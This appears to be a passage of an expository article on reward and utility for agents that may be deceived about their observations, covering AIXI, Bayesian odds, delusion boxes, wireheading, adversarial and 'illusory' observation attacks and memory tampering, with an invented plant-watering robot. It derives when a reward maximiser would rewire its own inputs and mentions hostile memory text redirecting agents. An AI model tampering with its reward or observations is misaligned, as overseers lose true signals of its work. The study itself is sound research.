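# Reward and utility definitions for agents that may be deceived about whether their observations are real

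## Agents, observations and the ways inputs can be false

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. The agent has no other contact with the world. If the information is false, the agent can reason correctly and still act badly. If the agent can falsify the information itself, it may have a motive to do so, depending on what its designers set it to maximise. One problem is how far an agent can tell whether its inputs are real. Another is what its reward or utility should depend on, given that it may never be able to tell. The formal work on both problems starts from a simple model of an agent and its environment.

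### The loop of actions and observations

At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which consists of everything that reaches it in that step. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose observations consist of a camera image, a microphone signal and other sensor data, and whose actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs. The agent's history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ. The environment is everything that turns actions into observations, including the camera's lens, its cable and whatever somebody has put in front of the lens.

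An agent does not know its environment, so it works with environment hypotheses, each a complete candidate account of how the agent's actions lead to its observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, represents them as computer programs that take a sequence of actions and output a sequence of observations. A program may also track things it never outputs, such as what is happening behind a closed door. These make up the hidden state, the unobserved condition of the world that produces the observations.

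Before the first step the agent gives each hypothesis q a prior probability P(q). As the history h grows, it revises these by Bayes' rule:

P(q | h) = P(h | q) · P(q) / P(h)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the actions in h, and P(h) is the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. For a hypothesis with no randomness, P(h | q) is either 1 or 0, so a single wrong prediction eliminates it. A hypothesis with randomness only gains or loses weight. Hibbard gives the example of a program that produces the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the agent has seen 1, 0, 1, then P(h | q) for this program is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. For a program that tosses a fair coin, it would be 0.125. These values are so close that an agent that favoured one of the programs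 beforehand will go on favouring it.

### Reward, utility and expected value

To choose an action, the agent also needs a measure of how good outcomes are. A reward is a number that the agent receives as part of its observation. In chess, it could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. A utility function is part of the agent's own definition and assigns a number to each possible outcome. The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order, because the agent also takes into account how likely each outcome is.

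The literature has not always distinguished "reward" from "utility". Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, called the number the agent receives "credit" and used "utility" for the sum of the credits. He made the credit part of the input because people will be part of the machine's environment and want to dictate to it what is good and what is bad. In Hibbard's more general framework, a utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards, is the special case in which this function returns the latest reward.

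Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by a goal comes down to maximising the expected sum of a received number. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite this hypothesis but point out that the formal results in this area typically assume that the present state contains all the information the agent needs to predict what comes next. That assumption fails in their setting, and they let the agent maximise functions of the history other than the sum of rewards.

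For an agent with unreliable inputs the difference is easy to see. A reward has to travel, and it can change on the way. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) 

models the journey. In that paper's set-up a principal, for instance a chess judge, looks at the state of the world and issues a true reward, but the agent receives only an observed reward, which may differ. If the agent has altered its sensor to report 1 whatever happens, the observed reward is 1 after a loss too. A utility function does not travel, so nothing can corrupt it in transit. Its arguments are another matter. A utility that depends on the history depends on observations, and those may be false.

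Given a utility function u, the agent compares actions by expected value, a sum over the possible futures in which each future counts in proportion to its probability. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compute it step by step, and in simplified notation their rule is:

V(h, a) = Σₒ P(o | h, a) · [γₜ · u(hao) + maxₐ′ V(hao, a′)]

To evaluate action a after history h, the agent considers every observation o that might follow. For each one, it multiplies the utility of the extended history hao by a weight γₜ, which usually shrinks for distant steps, and adds the value of the best action available from there. Because the agent doesn't choose its observations, it then averages these sums, weighting each by the observation's probability P(o | h, a). These probabilities come from the environment hypotheses, each weighted by its probability given the history.

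Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before paying. Payments are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking action 2 is worth less despite its larger payment, with 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2 from the first step, 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8 from the second, and 2/3 in total.

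### AIXI

Much of the theory builds on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that could be computing its observations from its actions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so simpler environments start out more probable. AIXI discards every program that its history contradicts, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life. It needs no prior knowledge of the particular environment it is in. AIXI cannot be built because, as Hutter says, its actions are only "limit-computable", which means that a real computer could approach the right answer but could never confirm that it had reached it. Researchers have built rough approximations, one of which learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

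AIXI is outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to wonder whether the game will alter his brain. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use the same comparison and add that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, its rule for choosing actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this separation between agent and environment as the typical assumption in research on single reinforcement-learning agents.

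The separation between agent and environment keeps the environment from interfering with the agent's internal workings, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's observations are accurate. In the bare model, an observation cannot be false, because it is whatever the environment outputs. To call it false, one has to specify which part of the world it appears to report on and show that it came from somewhere else. Such an observation is called a spoofed input.

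### Four kinds of falsity

In self-delusion, the agent falsifies its own inputs. Ring and Orseau model this with a delusion box, a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. To the agent, a world with such a box is an environment like any other, so even an agent like AIXI can delude itself. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, has a grid with one special tile. An agent that steps on the tile can alter its sensors so that every reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶, far more than it could collect by playing as intended.

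Raising a reward signal in this way is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through a wire. Wireheading and delusion overlap but are not the same. An agent may wirehead by changing only the reward and leave the rest of its observations accurate. It may also leave the program that calculates its reward unchanged and feed it fake observations, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes. A false input that an agent arranges for itself is not always a delusion. Hibbard remarks that he can spend an evening watching a film and keep his beliefs about the real world intact, because he knows that the film is make-believe.

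Outside deception occurs when someone or something other than the agent falsifies its inputs, such as an intruder who swaps a video feed or another agent that lies. The deceived agent need not gain anything from this, even by its own measure. Unlike a broken sensor, a deliberate deceiver can choose a falsehood based on how it expects the agent to react. One response is to keep track of where information came from. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends treating a first-hand observation differently from a claim by an untrusted agent. This is sensible but limited, because first-hand observations also arrive through a channel, and anyone who controls that channel can falsify them.

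In a fully simulated environment, a program supplies all of the agent's inputs and receives all of its actions. The program runs on a computer in an outer world that the agent may never observe. The simulation argument in philosophy concerns how likely anyone is to be in this position. An agent that doubts a camera can sometimes check it against a second sensor, but in a full simulation the program supplies that sensor's readings too. Whether the inputs are false depends on what the agent takes them to be about. Someone who knows he is playing a war game is not deceived by the images on the screen, but he would be mistaken if he took them for reports of a real battle.

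Altered memory differs from the other three because it corrupts the agent's history rather than its incoming observations. An agent with a spoofed camera is still right that it received a green picture yesterday, but an agent with an altered memory may be wrong about what it received, and will then apply Bayes' rule correctly to a history that never happened. AIXI avoids this problem because it is assumed to remember its whole history perfectly. A physical agent's memory is stored in part of the world, so other physical processes can change it.

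In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study what happens when the environment can write to the agent's memory, whether by accident, as in amnesia after a car crash, or through an adversary. They count a remembered history as true if it contains exactly as many steps as have taken place and if each new memory extends the previous one without changing it. Any other history is counterfeit. An agent with a fixed rule for choosing actions has one good test, which is to work out what it would have done at each point in the record. If a recorded action differs, the record is counterfeit.

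An environment can alter the agent's record and still pass this test. Suppose it lets the record grow by some number of steps, cuts off half of the new part, changes the last remaining observation, and then lets the record grow again. The remaining actions still match the agent's rule because the agent took them before the changed observation. The environment can repeat this indefinitely, erasing more and more of the agent's past without the agent detecting it.

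Present-day software agents that keep written notes can also be misled by false notes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) examines agents that learn by writing in memory files. One agent had written that towers of blocks had to be built by throwing the blocks, when placing them worked better. After the experimenters erased this false belief, the agent built a taller tower. Nobody had tampered with the file. The experimenters had selected this agent and two others for such editing, so the case shows that a false memory can hurt performance, but not how often this happens. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* warns that memory can also be tampered with, and that hostile text in an agent's memory can redirect its behaviour long after the agent encountered it.

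### The robot, the plant and the camera

One example will serve from here on. It is an invention for illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment.

A robot waters a plant that it sees only through a camera. Each day is one time step, the day's picture is the observation, and the health of the plant is the hidden state. The robot has two environment hypotheses:

- **The feed is genuine.** The plant is healthy, and the picture green, on 90% of days. Each day is independent of the others.
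- **The feed is a recorded loop.** Someone has replaced the camera's signal with a recording, and the picture is green every day. The robot is now watering blind, and the plant is healthy on half the days.

The prior probability is 1% for the loop and 99% for the genuine feed. Utility is 1 for each day the plant is healthy and 0 for each day it is not, whatever the picture looks like.

This is a case of outside deception, but small changes would turn it into the other kinds. The robot could tape a photograph of a green plant over its own lens. The plant, the camera and the watering can could all be parts of a program. Or the camera could work properly while someone edits the robot's log of past pictures.

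## What past observations can show about whether inputs are real

The robot that waters the plant starts out 99% confident that its camera feed is genuine. Each day brings one more picture, and Bayes' rule fixes how far that picture should move it. The sums are easiest in odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other. The odds of the loop to the genuine feed begin at 1 to 99. A green picture is certain if the feed is a loop and has a probability of 0.9 if the feed is genuine, so every green picture multiplies the odds by 1/0.9, which is 10/9. After n green pictures in a row:

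odds of loop to genuine feed = (1/99) · (10/9)ⁿ

| Green pictures in a row | Probability of the loop | Chance of such a run from a genuine feed | Chance that the plant is healthy tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 90% |
| 20 | 8% | 12% | 87% |
| 44 | 51% | 1% | 70% |
| 60 | 85% | 0.2% | 56% |

The last column is also the robot's expected utility for tomorrow. It falls as the good pictures pile up.

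If 10,000 robots were in this position, 100 would be watching a loop, and all 100 would see 44 green pictures in a row. About 96 of the 9,900 with a genuine feed would see the same thing. A robot that has seen this run therefore has a roughly even chance of being in either group.

The loop hypothesis allows no brown pictures, so a single one refutes it, and the odds stay at zero however many green pictures follow. If the robot allowed for one brown picture in every thousand, a brown picture would instead multiply the odds by 0.001/0.1, or 1/100. A robot at even odds would then give the loop a probability of about 1%, and later green pictures could raise it again.

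### When the forgery matches the statistics

Suppose the forger is more careful and shows a brown picture on a random tenth of the days, whatever the state of the plant. Green now has a probability of 0.9 and brown a probability of 0.1 under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 1 to 99 however many pictures the agent sees. Yet the plant is healthy on 90% of days if the pictures are real and on half of them if they are forged.

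The forger has to match the genuine share of green days exactly to avoid leaving evidence in the pictures. But if the forged feed is green on 89% of days instead of 90%, the evidence is so weak that the odds of forgery would take about 23 years on average to climb from 1:99 to 1:1. A recording can also have the right share of green days and still give itself away by repeating. If the robot's hypotheses include a recording that restarts every 30 days, a brown picture exactly 30 days after an earlier brown one makes that hypothesis ten times more probable relative to a genuine feed. The robot can also test the feed by holding its arm in front of the lens, since a forger who hasn't prepared for this will fail to show the arm. The value of such a check depends on what the robot gives up to make it and what it would do with the result. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent only if they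 assign the same probability to every sequence of observations after every sequence of actions.

When two hypotheses q₁ and q₂ do agree in this way, no observation can separate them. The proof is short. Equivalence means that P(h | q₁) = P(h | q₂) for every history h. Divide Bayes' rule for q₁ by Bayes' rule for q₂, and P(h) cancels:

P(q₁ | h) / P(q₂ | h) = [P(h | q₁) / P(h | q₂)] · [P(q₁) / P(q₂)] = P(q₁) / P(q₂)

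No history of observations changes the odds between the two hypotheses. Both may become more or less probable relative to a third, but by the same factor.

The effect on the agent's choices depends on its utility function. Suppose only hypotheses q₁ and q₂ are left, with prior probabilities p and 1 − p, and an action has expected utility V₁ under q₁ and V₂ under q₂. The action's overall expected utility is p·V₁ + (1 − p)·V₂. If utility depends only on the observations or the history, V₁ equals V₂, because equivalent hypotheses predict the same future observations, and p drops out. If utility depends on the hidden state, V₁ and V₂ can differ, and when they do, the result depends on p however much the agent observes. With the careful forger, tomorrow's expected utility is 0.896 for a robot that gives the forgery a prior of 1%, and 0.7 for a robot that gives it 50%. Even if both robots reason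 correctly, watching more of the same pictures will not reduce their disagreement.

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, chooses its prior by a rule that gives shorter programs higher probability. If describing a forger adds 20 bits to a program, the world with the forger starts out about a million times less probable than the same world without one. No experience can show an agent that this preference for short programs is right. The preference also fits poorly with ordinary knowledge, since people tamper with cameras more often than one time in a million.

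### Attacks on the observations of trained agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning study the problem as attacks on observations, in which someone alters what a trained agent receives so that it acts badly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early formal model, the state-adversarial decision process. When the world is in state s, the adversary shows the agent a different state from a permitted set around s, but the world continues from s. For example, a car with a faulty satellite position plans its route from where it seems to be and may hit a real wall.

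In an ordinary decision process, some fixed rule for choosing actions is always at least as good as any rule that involves chance. Zhang and colleagues proved that this no longer holds when an adversary controls the observations. In their three-state example, the adversary misreports the states so that the normally best rule picks the wrong action everywhere and gets no reward. An agent that acts at random gets some reward because its actions don't depend on the observations. They also proved that, among policies that use only the current observation, there may be no policy that is best in every state, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another.

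The loss from an attack is at most a constant times the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that a permitted alteration can cause, so their practical remedy was to add a penalty during training for changing behaviour in response to small alterations. On a simulated walking task called Humanoid, an ordinary agent averaged 5,271 points when left alone and 884 under the most damaging of five attacks. An agent trained with the penalty averaged 6,624 when left alone and 6,074 under the most damaging attack. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible, while an agent trained with the penalty still scored 21.

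Ignoring small differences between observations and the truth doesn't protect an agent from a replaced video feed, which can differ from the truth by any amount. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies how much damage an adversary can do when its alterations can be any size but are limited in how detectable they are. The victim knows that an attack is possible and how the genuine environment behaves, and it applies the best available statistical test to its own history. During the attack, it gets no separate reward signal that might reveal the truth.

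Franzmeyer and colleagues measure detectability by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's histories without the attack and under it. This is the average, over histories from the unattacked environment, of the logarithm of the ratio between a history's probability without the attack and its probability under attack. It indicates how much evidence a history can be expected to contain. For the forger whose feed is green on 89% of days, the divergence is about 0.0005 per day. For the forger who matches the genuine feed exactly, it is zero, so no test does better than guessing. They call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack.

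Their smallest example has two starting states, which occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An adversary does the most harm by always misreporting the state, but the victim then sees the rarer state two-thirds of the time and can tell that something is wrong. If the adversary always misreports the rarer state but misreports the more common one only half the time, the observed frequencies stay at 1/3 and 2/3. The victim's expected reward is 1 with no attack, 0 under the detectable attack and 1/6 under the undetectable one.

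They also prove a result similar to the one about the two feeds. For every environment with an adversary, there is an ordinary environment with a hidden state that gives the victim exactly the same learning problem. The victim can therefore learn from its observations how its inputs behave, but not whether an adversary is influencing them.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested attacks on agents in four simulated control tasks. They gave the agents an anomaly detector set to raise a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary episodes. At the larger of two attack strengths, the detector flagged between 96% and 100% of episodes under an older kind of attack. It flagged fewer than 4% under attacks trained to be hard to detect, and about 3%, its false-alarm rate, under perfect attacks. The damage was often severe. An agent that balances a pole on a cart scored 500 without an attack, 11 under the hard-to-detect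 attack and 30 under the perfect one. In a hopping task, though, the perfect attack lowered the score only from 958 to 679.

Ten graduate students also watched short clips of two of the tasks and marked those in which the system seemed different from the one in an introductory video. They marked more than 80% of clips under the older attacks, 34% of clips with no attack, and 32% under the hard-to-detect attack. This is not a strong test, because there were only ten participants and they marked a third of the normal clips. The detector results also need careful interpretation, because the researchers adjusted the permitted divergence to the detector's sensitivity on each task. The low detection rates therefore show what an attacker who knows the detector can do, and a better detector might catch the same attack. No detector that relies on observations alone can catch a perfect attack, so Franzmeyer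 and colleagues recommend protecting the sensors and hardware as well as improving detection. In Bayesian terms, securing the camera lowers the prior probability of a forgery, which more images could not do.

Researchers later noticed a drawback of training agents to ignore small alterations. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) examines how this training affects an agent's value function, its estimate of the reward that each action will lead to. An agent counts as robust here if its top-ranked action stays the same for every observation within a distance ε of the true one. For example, an agent might have two actions and two states, A and B, at a distance of 1 from each other, with ε = 0.05. In state A the first action is worth 0.005 and the second 0. In state B they are worth 0.8 and 1, so the second is better. If the agent's estimates are accurate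 in both states and change in a straight line between them, its top-ranked action changes at a distance of 0.024 from A. That is less than ε, so the agent isn't robust. Estimates of 0.8 and 0.7 in state A would make it robust and still rank the right action first, but they would overstate that action's value by a factor of 160.

Korkmaz proves that the kind of penalty Zhang and colleagues used can reward such errors. In one small decision problem, a value function that exaggerates the best action and reverses the order of the other two achieves a better training score than the true values do. Experiments on Atari games suggest that this distortion also happens in practice. In *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz compares ordinary agents with agents trained by another robust method, RADIAL. In the game RoadRunner, an ordinary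 agent did only slightly worse when it took the action it ranked second, while the robust agent did much worse. The robust agent was also worse at identifying the worst action. Korkmaz interprets these results as the loss of an ability that ordinary agents share with humans, but a comparison of action rankings can't establish that. The poor rankings still matter, because an agent that starts to doubt its camera has to consider actions other than its usual first choice, and an agent trained this way may have poor estimates of those alternatives.

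### When the memory may be false

All of these calculations assume that the agent correctly remembers what it received. Orseau and Ring drop that assumption. Their test, which compares recorded actions with the agent's own rule, does not detect an environment that keeps trimming the record. If the agent also had a trustworthy clock, and so always knew how many steps the record should contain, it could detect trimming but not a wholly fabricated record. Anyone who can predict what the agent would do can write a false past of the right length, containing the actions the agent would have chosen.

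The deterministic agent is therefore vulnerable because it is predictable, and how serious this is depends on its goal. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment can deceive an ordinary reward-maximising agent indefinitely, with or without a clock. In some environments, such an agent stops exploring and settles into behaviour that a program can compute. The same is true of an agent that aims only to predict correctly.

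A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to eliminate wrong environment hypotheses as fast as it can, seems safer. If its actions were predictable, two hypotheses could differ only in the results of an action it never takes, and it would never find out which was right. This would contradict an earlier result that such an agent eventually learns its environment. The conclusion drawn from this is that an environment can alter the agent's memory only a finite number of times without leaving a detectable inconsistency. The argument has an acknowledged gap, since a forger might transform a genuine record systematically, such as by exchanging one symbol for another, without predicting anything. Encrypting the record is not a general solution, because the agent would have to be able to write to its own memory, and not every environment allows that.

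Acting at random can help, for much the same reason as in the work of Zhang and colleagues. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that records the agent's second action and from then on rewards the agent only for taking a different one. Whenever the agent repeats the recorded action, the environment gives it the same memory as before. A deterministic agent with the same memory makes the same choice, so it repeats the action forever and gets no reward. With two actions available, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets the reward half the time. This advantage is specific to environments like this one, where an identical memory leads a deterministic agent to repeat an unrewarded action. In an environment that always rewards the same action, tossing a coin would lose half the reward.

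Randomness also weakens the agent's only check on its past. An agent that chooses actions at random can't determine what it would have done at a given step, so a recorded action is no longer strong evidence that its history is real. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could verify its history.

Once the agent accepts that its memory may be false, it can no longer apply Bayes' rule to its history, because it doesn't know what its history is. It has only its present memory m, and it may not even know how many steps have passed. Orseau and Ring propose a way to give m a probability. For an environment that takes no notice of the agent's actions, the formula is:

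P(m) = Σ_q P(q) · (1/Γ) · Σ γₜ, where the inner sum covers the steps t at which q produces m

Each hypothesis q contributes its prior probability times the share of its weighted lifetime that the agent would spend with memory m. The weight γₜ of step t shrinks over time, and Γ is the sum of all the weights. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. A hypothesis that produces m at every even step gets 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3, while one that produces m only at step ten gets 1/1024. If the two had equal priors, an agent with memory m should favour the first by about 341 to 1. For environments that do respond to actions, the formula averages over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken, since it can't be sure which one it took.

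The weights make the sum over an endless lifetime converge, but they also make early steps more probable than late ones without any basis in the evidence, and different weights would give different answers. Orseau and Ring suspect that no perfect way of assigning these probabilities exists. The earlier result still holds, because two hypotheses that give the present memory the same probability keep their prior odds, but the agent has less evidence to use.

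### Can a sceptical hypothesis undermine its own evidence?

The physicist Sean Carroll has an argument about Boltzmann brains that seems to dispose of some sceptical hypotheses without any prior. Boltzmann brains are conscious configurations of matter that form by chance. Some cosmological theories imply a universe so large that it contains vast numbers of them, including many with exactly the same experiences as a given human reader. If such a theory is true, that reader is probably a Boltzmann brain. But a Boltzmann brain's memories of physics lectures and telescope data are random, so they give it no reason to believe the theory. Carroll calls such a position "cognitively unstable". According to 4gravitons' blog post *Boltzmann Brains, Evil Demons, and Why It’s Occasionally a Good Idea* (2017), he avoids it by holding that the universe will never contain Boltzmann brains.

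If this reasoning worked in general, an agent could dismiss the idea that its inputs are false, since any evidence for it would have come through those inputs. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, uses an example to show why the reasoning is too quick. A man swallows a pill from a bottle he thinks contains aspirin, then reads on the label that the drug is Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If he trusts his eyes, he should conclude that he took a drug that makes them untrustworthy, but if he doesn't trust them, he seems to have no reason to think he took it.

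Bayes' rule gives a definite and stable answer once the details are specified. If he was certain beforehand that he would see such a label only if he had taken Labelscramble, he should conclude that he has taken it. He doesn't need to trust what the label says, only to know when he would see it. Suppose instead that he had considered fifty things that might have gone wrong, all equally probable at the start and equally likely to produce this label. He should now be confident that something is wrong, but give Labelscramble a probability of only about 2%. Now suppose that real Labelscramble hallucinations are strings of a hundred random characters, while mislabelled bottles always carry the name of a real drug. A readable label is then strong evidence that something is wrong and almost conclusive evidence that the cause isn't Labelscramble.

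The robot's suspicion of the loop has the same structure. Its evidence is that it received 44 green pictures, which is true whether or not the plant was green. The case is harder if the robot learns about forgeries through the camera itself, because this looks just like Carroll's circle. Suppose there is a 2% chance that thieves are at work in the town. If they are, they have replaced half of all camera feeds, and if they aren't, every feed is genuine. The prior probability of a loop is then 1%, as before. One day the camera shows a newspaper with a report of the thefts. If the feed is genuine, the report is good evidence that thieves are at work, which makes a loop more likely. If the feed is a loop, the newspaper is whatever the thieves chose to show.

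If a robot sees a report that thieves are replacing camera feeds with looped recordings, how much it should doubt its own feed depends on how often it assumes the thieves would include such a report in their recordings. Suppose a genuine camera would show the report with a probability of 50% if there are thieves and 0.1% if there are none. If the thieves would include it in only 1% of their recordings, the probability that the robot is watching a loop rises from 1% to just 1.6%. The robot then believes that thieves are at work but that its own feed is almost certainly genuine. If they would include it in half their recordings, the probability of a loop rises to about 46%. Both conclusions are stable.

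Elga treats Boltzmann brains similarly. If someone thinks he is probably an ordinary human even if the universe is large, he can accept the cosmology. If he thinks that in a large universe he is probably a Boltzmann brain, he should doubt that he is an ordinary human in a large universe. He should then divide his confidence among the alternatives, such as being an ordinary human in a small universe, according to how well each predicts his experience. Elga acknowledges that this analysis assumes a disputed rule for reasoning about which observer one is.

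Some philosophers deny that agents with the same observations must have the same evidence. On a view that Elga associates with Timothy Williamson, people's evidence includes facts about the tables and telephones around them, which already rules out their being Boltzmann brains. By the same reasoning, a robot with a genuine camera would have better evidence than a robot with a perfect forgery, even though their pictures match. This may be the right account of what each robot knows, but it doesn't help either robot choose an action, because a rule for choosing actions can only use what the robot receives, and both receive the same input.

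Carroll's argument does not help against a perfect forgery either, because the robot's suspicion of forgery does not rest on evidence that a forgery would undermine. The robot has a 1% prior that the feed is forged. If that figure comes from a reliable source, such as the maker's records of break-ins, the possibility that this feed is forged is no reason to change it.

The argument has more force against hypotheses that would make the agent's reasoning unreliable. The man with the pill bottle and the robot can still work out what to believe, because the drug affects only how he reads labels and the loop affects only the robot's pictures. A Boltzmann brain's sense that it has followed an argument could be as accidental as its memories. Orseau and Ring raise the corresponding problem for artificial agents when they ask what would happen if the environment could modify the agent's code. An agent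 that checks its record against what it would have done assumes that it is the same agent that made the record. If its code may have changed since then, a mismatch could mean either that the memory is false or that it is a true memory of an earlier agent with different code.

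## Reward and utility defined on observations

For an agent that cannot observe the hidden state directly, the simplest thing to maximise is a quantity contained in its observations, such as a reward signal or a count of green pictures. The agent can calculate this quantity without knowing anything about the hidden state. But if the agent can also change its own observations, it can raise the quantity without improving anything its designers cared about.

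Designers often face a milder version of this problem. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore. It soon learns to drive in circles instead. The robot's inputs are accurate, but its reward rule is poorly chosen. With a delusion box, even a well-chosen rule can fail, because the agent controls the rule's inputs.

### The delusion box

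Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment is the ordinary world, which for the plant-watering robot includes the plant and the watering can. The delusion box sits between this world and the agent, so every observation passes through it. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program d to the box. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box runs d on it, and the agent receives the result, o = d(oᵉ).

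The program is a function from observations to observations. It starts as the identity function, which leaves observations unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that turns every brown picture green, or with one that changes only the reward. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot react to the agent's choice of program.

The agent has to learn that its actions divide in this way, just as it learns everything else about its environment. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough for P(DB), the probability it assigns to the existence of a box, to be as high as the argument requires.

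The agent still chooses the action with the highest expected value, using the same step-by-step rule as before, but the weight w(t, k) on the utility of step k now depends on both k and t, the step at which the agent is deciding. Ring and Orseau apply this rule to four agents that differ only in their utility function u and weights w.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
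| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, all equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, with the weight halving each time |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, all equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −P(h), where P(h) is the total prior probability of the environment hypotheses that fit the history | Only the step that lies m steps ahead |

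### How the four agents use the box

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. To see when this pays, write p for P(DB) and r for the agent's average reward when it leaves the box alone. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so its average reward is at least p. If it doesn't try, it gets r if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't, so its average is at most p·r + (1 − p). Using the box is certainly better once

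p > p·r + 1 − p

which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r). An agent with an average honest reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time its probability passes 0.67. With an average of 0.9 the figure is 0.91, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain.

These figures are upper limits, because the derivation assumes the worst result for an agent that tries a box that doesn't exist, and the best result for an agent in a world without one. But the program for the box is a separate part of the action, and sending it when there is no box may leave the agent's reward unchanged. If so, and if r is less than 1, the agent does better by trying the box whenever the probability that one exists is above zero.

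All of this applies to agents defined as reward maximisers. A separate objection is that a system trained with rewards need not pursue them.

A goal-seeking agent can use the box to reach its goal sooner. Suppose the robot's goal is to receive three pictures in a row of the plant in flower, which would take ten days by gardening. Because the weight halves with each day, success on day ten is worth 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024. With the box, the robot can show itself the three pictures in three days, which is worth 2⁻³, or 1/8, if the box exists. The robot will therefore use the box by the time p passes 1/128, or just under 1%. In general, if the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal has length s and reaching the goal without the box takes l steps, the threshold is 2^(s − l), so each extra day of gardening halves it.

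The prediction-seeking agent tries to get observations it can predict. An ideal predictor makes about −log₂ P(q) mistakes in an environment q with prior probability P(q), because each mistake rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining probability. If the true environment has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent may make about 100 mistakes before it learns how everything works. But if all the environments with a box have a combined prior of 2⁻¹⁰, about ten mistakes are enough to learn that a box exists. Once the agent considers this more likely than not, it can program the box to show a predictable sequence, such as the same picture every day, and make no more mistakes. Without a box, letting the plant die might work almost as well, because a dead plant looks much the same every day.

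A knowledge-seeking agent gets less utility if it fakes its own observations. Suppose it has eight environment hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/8. All of them include a box that the agent can program to replace the camera's pictures, and they differ only in which of the eight possible sequences of green and brown pictures the camera will produce over the next three days. If the agent programs the box to show green every day, all eight hypotheses predict the result, so none is eliminated and the utility is −1. If it looks at the genuine pictures, each one eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses, so after three days one is left and the utility is −1/8.

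Ring and Orseau make the same argument in general terms. A self-written signal can't reduce P(h) below the combined prior of all the environments that contain a box, but genuine observations can reduce it towards the prior of the true environment alone. They conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently, though it may use it occasionally, for example to find out whether the box works. The argument applies only to programs that destroy information. A program that swaps green and brown destroys no information, because the agent can swap them back in its calculations.

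The optimal agent here knows how its environment will respond to every action, but it still scores a history by how many hypotheses that history would eliminate for an agent that didn't know. Ring and Orseau expect a knowledge-seeker that has to learn its environment to behave in much the same way, but they don't prove it. Throughout the paper, they support their "statements" with "arguments" and give full proofs only where they can.

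The box also affects what each agent can still learn about the world. A reinforcement-learning agent has to change only its reward, so the rest of its input can stay accurate. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and perceive as well as before. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they no longer receive accurate information about the world.

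Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine, because the real world offers many ways to deceive oneself. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that a knowledge-seeker avoids the box, because its utility depends on learning about the inner environment. A plant owner wouldn't want a robot with this goal, since it might stop watering the plant to find out what happens.

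### When the agent has to protect its code

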